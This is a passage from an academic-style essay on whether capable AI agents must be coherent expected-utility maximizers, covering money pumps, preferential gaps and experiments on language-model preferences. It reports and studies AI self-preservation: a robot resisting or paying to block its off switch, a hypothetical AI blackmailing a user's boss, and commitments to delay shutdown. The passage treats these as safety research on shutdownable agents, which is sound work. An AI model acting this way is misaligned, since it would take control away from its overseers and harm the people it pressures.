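Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, designers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton does not say that a superintelligence must be built this way, so his view makes immoral superintelligence unlikely at most. Language models show a good grasp of morality, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. Dung's distinction still applies, since a system may understand what its users mean but still have other aims.

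Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that real-world intelligence cannot be separated from values. Animals evolved to notice whatever matters to their survival. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement that the berry is bad. In Heylighen's view, any intelligence needs such shortcuts because it could never examine every option. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A language model that chose a 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary by comparing every possibility would have to consider 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers. He concludes that an agent that judged everything by a single goal would never finish calculating.

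Heylighen's objection is sound against an agent that examines every possibility, as AIXI does. But chess programs beat the best human players without looking at 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. They concentrate on promising moves, and a program trained to lose could learn which moves were promising for losing. An agent needs some sense of what is relevant, but that depends on its goal. Even agents with opposed goals may attend to many of the same facts, as a poisoner and a doctor do with a drug. Heylighen also argues that a paperclip maximizer could never list and remove every obstacle, from termites to sunspots. But it could still make an enormous number of paperclips by dealing only with the obstacles that seemed likely to reduce its output most.

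Heylighen's evolutionary argument covers minds that evolved, which tend to have values connected with survival. His claim that the thesis "does not apply" to language models rests on how people train them. The models learn to continue human writing, most of which takes ordinary morality for granted, so the words they learn to produce are usually decent as well as relevant. That is a good reason to expect certain goals from certain buildable minds, and it does not conflict with the claim that other combinations are possible. But if his argument about calculation succeeded, no physical mind could be a single-minded superintelligence, which would contradict Armstrong's second step.

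Heylighen overstates how closely knowledge and values go together, even in language models. He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would propose feeding people into it. But novels and histories contain many murderous plans, and a model that learns to continue such texts also learns what those plans look like. Earlier in the same paper, Heylighen describes how an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends extra training to prevent this.

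## Does becoming more capable force an agent to become more rational?

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that highly capable agents will pursue their goals consistently, even if those goals differ widely. If they are right, only weaker minds can be incoherent, and the gap between physically possible minds and rational minds closes as capability rises.

The best-known argument for this comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to behave like the rational agents of economics. He gave the reasoning in a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), roughly as follows:

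1. A system with a goal will try to improve its own software and hardware, because a better algorithm helps it with everything it does afterwards.
2. An accidental change of goal could turn all its later work against its present goal, so it will study itself and make its goals explicit before it changes anything.
3. Inconsistent preferences can cost it resources and bring nothing in return.
4. So it will remove its inconsistencies, if this is not too expensive.
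5. An agent with no such inconsistencies left behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Animals and companies face a weaker version of this pressure. Rivals exploit only the irrational habits they have noticed, so natural selection and markets correct only those. Omohundro thinks a system that can examine its own design will also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. He doubts that designers could prevent this by forbidding the system to edit its own code, since it might build a second machine to do the work.

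The condition about expense weakens the conclusion considerably. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the paper, notes that Omohundro accepts that real agents can be only approximately rational. His later slides, Self-Aware Systems' *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), state that "Full rationality is too expensive." In the slides he considers minds that something else has shaped for a purpose, as evolution shapes organisms to survive and researchers shape AI systems to be helpful. A rational shaper picks the system that best serves the shaper's goals, out of those its resources allow. Like Russell and Subramanian's best program for a given machine, that system may be far from coherent.

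### The money pump

The claim that inconsistency harms an agent usually rests on a money pump, a series of trades that the agent makes willingly but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the robot bartender will pay $2 for a lemon when it has none, and will sell a lemon for $1 when it has one. A trader sells it a lemon for $2 and buys the lemon back for $1. The robot again has no lemon, and it has lost a dollar. If it starts with $100, it has $1 left after 99 rounds and can no longer afford a lemon.

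The pump works only because the robot's buying price is higher than its selling price. A robot that would pay at most $1 for a lemon and sell one for no less than $2 also values lemons differently depending on whether it has one. But no trader can pump it, because it refuses to trade at any price between $1 and $2.

An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody sets out to exploit it. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she lives in Memphis and each journey costs $100, she will go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and be $300 poorer. She preferred each city to the one she was leaving, so she has no reason to stop there.

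### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

The step from avoiding such losses to maximizing expected utility relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences among lotteries if and only if they meet four conditions. Two of these are transitivity and completeness (for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent). The other two concern gambles. For any lotteries X, Y and Z, where pX + (1 − p)Z is a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise:

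- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

We can derive the robot's utilities from its preferences among drinks. It likes gin best and whisky least, with rum in between. Given the other conditions, continuity ensures that the robot is indifferent between rum for certain and some gamble between gin and whisky. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of gin, we can assign gin a utility of 10, whisky 0 and rum 6. Independence then lets us replace rum with that gamble wherever rum appears in a more complicated lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of gin, and the robot prefers the lottery where that chance is highest.

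None of this involves trades or losses. The theorem applies to agents that already meet its conditions, so predicting that advanced AI will meet them requires a separate argument.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Even if advanced AI does meet the conditions, this may tell us very little about what it will do. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Bales points out that the agent may value a banana most at the time of the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, so that each trade gets it what it wants even though its preferences seem circular.

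The AI researcher Rohin Shah made the point general. Let h be everything that has happened to an agent so far, and a an action. Whatever the agent does, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then maximizes U at every step. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximizes its utility function, but it does not try to gather resources or protect its off switch. So a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed or dangerous.

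*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but replies that a system will seem goal-directed when it is useful to model it as maximizing utility. Saying that a chess program "is trying to win" is a short description that helps to predict thousands of games. The utility function for the twitching robot is as long as a full record of its twitches, and nobody could write it down without already knowing the twitches. This is a good reason to care about simple utility functions, but the four conditions don't require a utility function to be simple.

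Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes agents towards consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. An agent that already cares about outcomes but has conflicting preferences does worse by its own standards than it could, so it has a reason to resolve the conflict. Training can have a similar effect. A system that earns reward for finishing a long task loses reward when it repeats steps without making progress, so training tends to remove that behaviour.

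Both replies assume an agent, or a trainer, that cares about results. Shah accepts that people will probably build goal-directed systems. He objects to deriving this from a theorem, when the real reasons are what people want from AI and how they train it.

### "There are no coherence theorems"

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless a utility function can represent its preferences. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examines the cited results and finds that none of them establishes this claim.

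| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit a utility function if and only if they meet the four conditions | Any mention of losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Incoherent degrees of belief can lead an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
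| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | A reason for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as a full ranking. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro, describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as proving that all agents that don't maximize expected utility are exploitable. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) does offer money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a similar argument for continuity that involves no guaranteed loss. But his arguments for the last three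 conditions assume completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails.

Shah replied in the comments with a short theorem. If an agent has a price for every swap between two possible worlds, and no series of swaps can return it to where it started with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Shah noted that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics, but Shah still thought it unfair to accuse earlier writers of an error, because nobody lists every assumption when summarizing a theorem in English. Either way, completeness is the assumption that a defender of the argument has to justify.

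### How an agent with a gap escapes the pump

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, like someone choosing between two identical pots of $10, who would prefer either pot if it had an extra dollar. Or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Having to choose does not remove a gap, since she can pick the egg or the album arbitrarily.

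The usual money-pump argument for completeness relies on arbitrary choices. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a $10 bill. A trader offers the album in exchange for both. If the agent accepts, the trader offers the egg and $9 for the album. The agent has no preference between the album and either package, so suppose it decides each trade by tossing a coin.

| Final holding | Coin toss at each offer | Coin toss, but remembers what it turned down |
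|---|---|---|
| Egg and $10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Album | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Egg and $9 | 1/4 | 0 |

One time in four, the first agent ends up with the egg and $9 when it could have kept the egg and $10. The second agent follows Thornley's policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It has already given up the egg and $10, so it refuses the egg and $9 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg and $9 to the album. The traveler with circular preferences can't follow the same policy without going against a preference, because she would have to stay somewhere she likes less than the next city.

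The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose an agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it likes B less than A, the policy rules out B. Taking C would go against its preferences only if it likes C less than B, in which case it also likes C less than A. Both remaining options would then be worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would have kept A. An agent that did not know what was coming might still suffer a loss, but this could be due to its ignorance rather than a flaw in its preferences.

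The policy requires the agent to remember its past choices. It also leaves the agent with fewer acceptable options as it turns more down, so over a long series of trades the agent may come to look like one with complete preferences. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict how AI will behave, though he doesn't argue for this. Thornley's example seems enough to show that an agent can keep a gap in its preferences without being exploitable, at least where it can foresee the offers.

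### Whether coherence is worth the price

Bales asks whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the cognitive abilities of a human or more, would avoid exploitation at all. Developers will put a great deal of work into making such systems competent, and it is natural to expect this work to remove anything a trader could exploit. Companies also face strong pressure to decide well, however, and many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

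- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Alice and Bob vote for X over Y, Bob and Carol for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice for Z over X. Each director is consistent, but the board has circular preferences. Such boards survive, presumably because few people can exploit them or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

A trader can work a money pump only if he knows the agent's preferences and has the right goods to offer. Most real exploitation takes other forms. Fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from the ignorance of others, and powerful states make threats. Making an AI's preferences perfectly coherent would not make it less vulnerable to these, so its developers might do better to teach it about finance. Checking a large set of preferences for consistency also takes a lot of computation.

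Bales considers an agent that designs its own successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop at least one of these. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, that successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The first agent prefers C, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome. Omohundro's self-improving system would therefore have a reason to hesitate before removing a cycle, although it may lose more by keeping it.

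Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites findings that many animals come closer than humans to meeting the conditions of expected utility theory. A mind that notices more distinctions can have preferences about more things, so it has more chances to contradict itself. Bales does not regard this as decisive, and a comparison between species is weak evidence about machines that can inspect their own code.

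Continuity is different, because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. Suppose an AI dreads some outcome so much that it will pay a penny to eliminate any risk of it, whether the risk is 10%, 0.001% or smaller. The AI gets something it values for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed, though the payment may look foolish.

Bales concludes that developers' efforts will push AI towards coherence without making it fully coherent. The push should be strongest in situations that arise often and in which someone is likely to exploit the system. This conclusion is much weaker than Omohundro's, but the evidence supports it better.

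### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley has proposed using a preferential gap to make AI safer. Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, since it wins no games while it is off. Making the robot exactly indifferent between stopping today and stopping tomorrow would be a fragile solution. If it is indifferent between a short run with 10 coins and a long run with 10 coins, one extra coin in the long run will make it prefer to keep going, and it may then spend coins to block the off switch. If the robot instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, it will still have no preference after the coin is added.

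The proposal's central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between two trajectories, or possible histories, only when they are the same length. It can prefer 10 coins to 9 when both trajectories are equally long, but it never prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one or the reverse.

Suppose blocking the off switch costs one coin. However long the robot then runs, it will end up with one coin fewer than it could have had in a run of that length. If it compares its options separately for each length, it has a reason to leave the switch alone and no reason to block it. The argument fails if blocking the switch is free, because the robot then has no reason against it and might do it half the time.

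Thornley and four co-authors trained simple agents along these lines in "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" (2024). The agents moved around gridworlds (small boards of squares) and collected coins until they were shut down. A button on the board delayed the shutdown. "Revisiting the shutdown problem" (2026) describes later experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues used the same general method to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which run on neural networks.

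The researchers score agents on two measures. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length. If L is the length of the run, it is

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where the sum covers all possible lengths l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness measures how well the agent does compared with the best possible result for the length it chose. Suppose the most it could collect is 2 coins in a short run and 5 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time and collects 2 coins and 4 coins respectively, its Usefulness is ½ × 2/2 + ½ × 4/5 = 0.9.

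An ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to press the button whenever more coins were available in the longer run. The researchers instead use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which pays less each time the agent repeats a length. The agent plays the same board many times in a row, and its reward in round i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, n is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m keeps a long run from earning more merely because it contains more coins. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has made ten short runs in a row, it can earn at most 0.59 for another short run but up to 1.69 for a long one. An agent that does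 not remember earlier rounds can't alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing at random.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues' agents learned to score close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds. This shows that training can produce the intended behavior while leaving the agents able to do their tasks well. But a gridworld agent has no concept of being switched off, so its random choice between run lengths is only indirect evidence that a more capable agent trained this way would decline to give anything up for a longer run.

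### Whether the gap would last

A capable agent with incomplete preferences might find a reason to complete them itself. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such agents can often do better by committing themselves to act as though their preferences were complete. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two situations an agent faces. If the toss lands tails, the agent can collect 8 coins in a long run, but only if it first spends 2 coins to delay its shutdown.

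| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 coins | 1 coin |
| Tails | 1 coin | 10 − 2 = 8 coins |

If the agent chooses a length at random after both heads and tails, it earns an average of 5.5 coins on short runs and 4.5 on long runs. Before the toss, it could instead commit to the short run after heads and the long run after tails. Half its runs would still be short, but it would now earn 10 coins on each short run and 8 on each long one. An agent that compares options separately for each run length would prefer this commitment, even though it means paying to delay shutdown after tails.

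DReST discourages such commitments during training, because an agent that always chooses the same length on a given board gets less reward. After training, nothing penalizes them. Further training for another purpose could also weaken the gap if it rewarded the agent for everything it achieved without adjusting for the length of the run.

Bales's argument about successors gives some reason to expect the gap to persist. If the agent built a successor that preferred long runs, the successor would sometimes give up coins to prolong a run. The original agent sees no benefit in the extra time, and for any given length it prefers more coins to fewer. But it might still build such a successor if the successor would collect enough more coins in runs of every length. The simplest money pumps therefore wouldn't remove the gap, but some opportunities to make a profitable commitment could.

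### Where incoherence is expensive

Circular preferences are most costly when an agent trades often, others can discover its preferences, and it does not notice that it is back where it started. A program that made thousands of trades a day, using code its rivals could read, might lose everything before anyone intervened. A company board with the same preferences might meet only once a month, and its members would probably remember having already paid to abandon the plan in front of them, so the board could go decades without changing the voting rule that produces those preferences.

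Incoherent beliefs are similar. A bookmaker who knows that an agent's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 110% can take its money every day, so an agent that bets on the weather has good reason to correct its probabilities. But a contradiction between two beliefs that never affect the same decision may not harm the agent for years, and finding it could take more computation than it would save.

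A preferential gap need not make an agent worse off, as long as the agent keeps a record of what it has turned down. If someone can erase that record between offers, the agent may still accept the egg and $9.

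## How coherent are today's AI systems?

If Bales is right, developers will make AI systems more coherent, but not fully coherent. Researchers have tested the coherence of language models, but they use the word for different things. Suppose a language model takes over from the robot bartender. It might rank the drinks consistently whenever someone asks, but make its favorites no more carefully than the rest. It might also spoil a different ingredient every night while always trying to make the same cocktail. We therefore need to separate how well a model's stated preferences fit together, whether they affect what it does, and how much its behavior varies between attempts at the same task.

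### Do the choices fit one ranking?

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer a question differently on different occasions. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times and record how often the model gives each answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and presented each pair in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

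They then looked for a utility function that could explain the choices. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the model picks x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights have an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. The formula treats the other 16% as noise around a single ranking. To test the fit, the researchers used it to predict choices that they had left out when estimating the utilities.

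The predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose preferences also contained fewer cycles. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. These models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, and that some of these values are alarming. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

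Later experiments partly support the trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models tended to pick options by their position, which easily produces cycles. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on a set of professional tasks, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. The paper emphasizes the figures for all the models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but cycles caused by picking options by position are little evidence about whether more capable models have better-ordered values.

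*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also found almost perfect transitivity when twelve models chose between investments that differed in risk and expected return. However, moving an investment to a different position on the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change a model's preferences. Both changes affected the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they mattered mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

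### Better options that win less often

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict what happens when the options change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list gradually better or worse. For an outcome such as receiving a generator, three new versions would describe worse generators and three would describe better ones. A model that prefers the original generator to some other outcome should normally also prefer a better generator to that outcome.

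The researchers call each set of seven versions a ladder. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write the ladders, and human reviewers picked out those that needed revision. They then kept the 100 ladders, out of 146, that passed a series of checks by another model, GPT-5.5, including that it ranked the seven steps in the intended order. Next, they compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which the model picked the lowest step over a given statement, and p₇ the share for the highest step. The model passes the monotonicity test for that ladder and statement if

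p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

The shares 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth share were 0.48, the model would fail because it would have picked the fifth step less often than the fourth. The researchers ran 3,000 such tests on each model. The table shows the percentage passed by the six models they tested both with and without reasoning (writing out thoughts before answering).

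| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Scores did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger standard model whether reasoning was on or off, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that smaller models may gain coherence from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but they did not test this.

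Reasoning mattered more than size within the GPT-5.4 family, since the smallest model with reasoning outscored both larger models without it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied better with the four conditions for expected utility when reasoning was on. Prompting a model to adopt an emotion such as fear, or altering its internal activity to produce one, made it comply slightly less well with them. But reasoning does not always help, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score on the ladders by almost nine points.

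Without reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 model chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.0% of the time, so the low scores do not come from confusion about which steps are better. Yet for most combinations of a ladder and an outside statement, at least one step did worse against the statement than the step below it.

A model that fails this test is inconsistent, but its preferences need not form a cycle. If it picks one generator over a holiday 95% of the time and a better generator over the holiday 90% of the time, it fails the test but still prefers both generators to the holiday. Its preferences form a cycle only if the share falls from above half to below half. So a model could produce very few cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment and still do badly on the ladders.

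A model could also fail the test by chance. If its true probabilities were the rising series from 0.10 to 0.90, and each trial were an independent draw, chance alone would produce at least one dip more than half the time. Chance probably matters less in the experiment itself, because the researchers used the least random setting and most shares were close to 0 or 1. An agent with a preferential gap could fail too, because it may still choose arbitrarily after one option improves slightly.

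However, a model can pass without responding to the ladder. If it always prefers the outside statement, every share is 0 and the series never falls. This may be reasonable, since even an excellent generator is worth less than many other things, but such cases test very little. Claude Opus 4.6's average share hardly changed from the bottom of the ladder to the top, which may partly explain its high score. With reasoning on, all three GPT-5.4 models also had fewer cases with a statistically detectable upward trend (66.3% instead of 77.2% for the standard model), so some of their improvement may come from series that had become flat.

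Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely a series that never changes direction could match each model's shares. The average fit was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so most failures were probably small departures from a clear trend. The models appear to have a rough order of preference that they apply unreliably.

Ajayi and colleagues found more failures on some topics than on others. With reasoning off, the average score was 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. But personal freedom had only three ladders and life and species only four, so the difference could reflect the particular statements used rather than the topics.

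### One noisy ranking or several

If noise around a single ranking causes these inconsistencies, they should follow a certain pattern. Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. If the noise is equally large for every option, the model should pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

p(x, z) ≥ max[p(x, y), p(y, z)].

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, checked this condition in seven models with published weights. The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In nearly all cases, their choices broke the condition more than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. They still did so when the researchers fixed the wording of the question and the order of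 the options.

Mazeika and colleagues' formula can violate this condition because it allows the noise to be larger for some outcomes than for others, but it can never produce a cycle in which the model picks each option over the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom the car should kill, the model usually picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

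A group of consistent voters can produce the same pattern, as the three company directors did with their plans. If someone picked one of the directors at random for each decision, X would beat Y two-thirds of the time, Y would beat Z two-thirds of the time, and X would beat Z only one-third of the time. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it, too, drew on several consistent rankings. In their formula, the probability of picking i over j is

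p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))].

Here πₖ is the chance that the model uses ranking k, αₖ is the chance that it then guesses, and θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking. The researchers then calculate an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if the model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time.

This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the choices about whom to sacrifice, the effective number was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for a set of human answers, and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B's effective number was 3.1.

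Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings as different value systems that the models absorbed from many authors and annotators. That is plausible for moral choices, but OLMo 3 7B also had 4.9 effective rankings for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. The extra rankings there presumably reflect different mistakes or ways of guessing. A mixture of rankings also does not explain every inconsistency, because Gemma 4 31B broke the condition on the moral choices even though one ranking fitted them best.

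Other tests have given mixed results too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices each. A single order of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 cases, but the model followed that order at least nine times out of ten in only 8. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one order. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical answers to different kinds of questions about what customers preferred. For every model, the answers as a whole could not have come from one set of dollar values. The differences were sometimes large enough to reverse which offer came out ahead, so someone using a model to choose for a customer could get a different result by asking another kind of question.

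### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated preferences, and a better test is whether a model acts to get what it says it prefers.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes, such as adopting a policy or saving people or animals that belong to a particular group. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. By the usual test, these models had very coherent preferences.

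The researchers then asked the models to write competition entries, and told them that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if their entry won. The entries were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told about the outcomes.

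If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries for the outcomes they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other prompt changes to see whether the models could write better entries and whether the judges would notice. Seven models and four tasks gave 28 combinations to check for each change.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of contests won by the first | Combinations with a clear gain |
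|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The high-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the essays. A bigger gap between the two utilities did not help, and neither did the prospect of saving 1,000 people. Letting the models reason before writing changed little. Telling a model to do its best usually did improve its essay, so the models had not already been writing as well as they could.

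When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5% of contests against entries written with no outcome at stake. The researchers had chosen causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so this may reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm. The result still shows that the promised outcome can affect a model's work, though a model could have doubted that its entry would save anyone.

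On Cherniak's account, something that wants an outcome must at least sometimes do what it believes would bring that outcome about. The fitted rankings in these competitions did not meet this condition, so they don't show what the models were trying to achieve. The models could still have had other aims, such as following instructions, that the questions about outcomes did not reveal. The experiment measured only the quality of short pieces of writing, and Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most advanced models.

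*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 24 character descriptions, then compared their answers on standard preference tests with how they played games against others. The test answers did not consistently account for how the models played, but preferences and habits estimated from one game helped predict how a model would play another. So a model's behavior may follow a pattern that its answers to direct questions do not capture.

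### Different mistakes on different attempts

A third group of experiments looks at repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of advanced AI will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of unrelated blunders. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of questions qᵢ, it is

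Σ Variance(qᵢ) / Σ Error(qᵢ).

The table applies the simplest version, which uses squared distances, to a question whose correct answer is 100.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 nine times in ten, 110 once in ten | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers replaced squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If y puts all the probability on the correct answer, f contains the model's probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is their geometric average over all attempts, rescaled to add up to 1, then

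E[D(y‖f)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)],

where E is the average over attempts. The first term on the right plays the role of squared bias, and the second that of variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about an AI's attitude to things like being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

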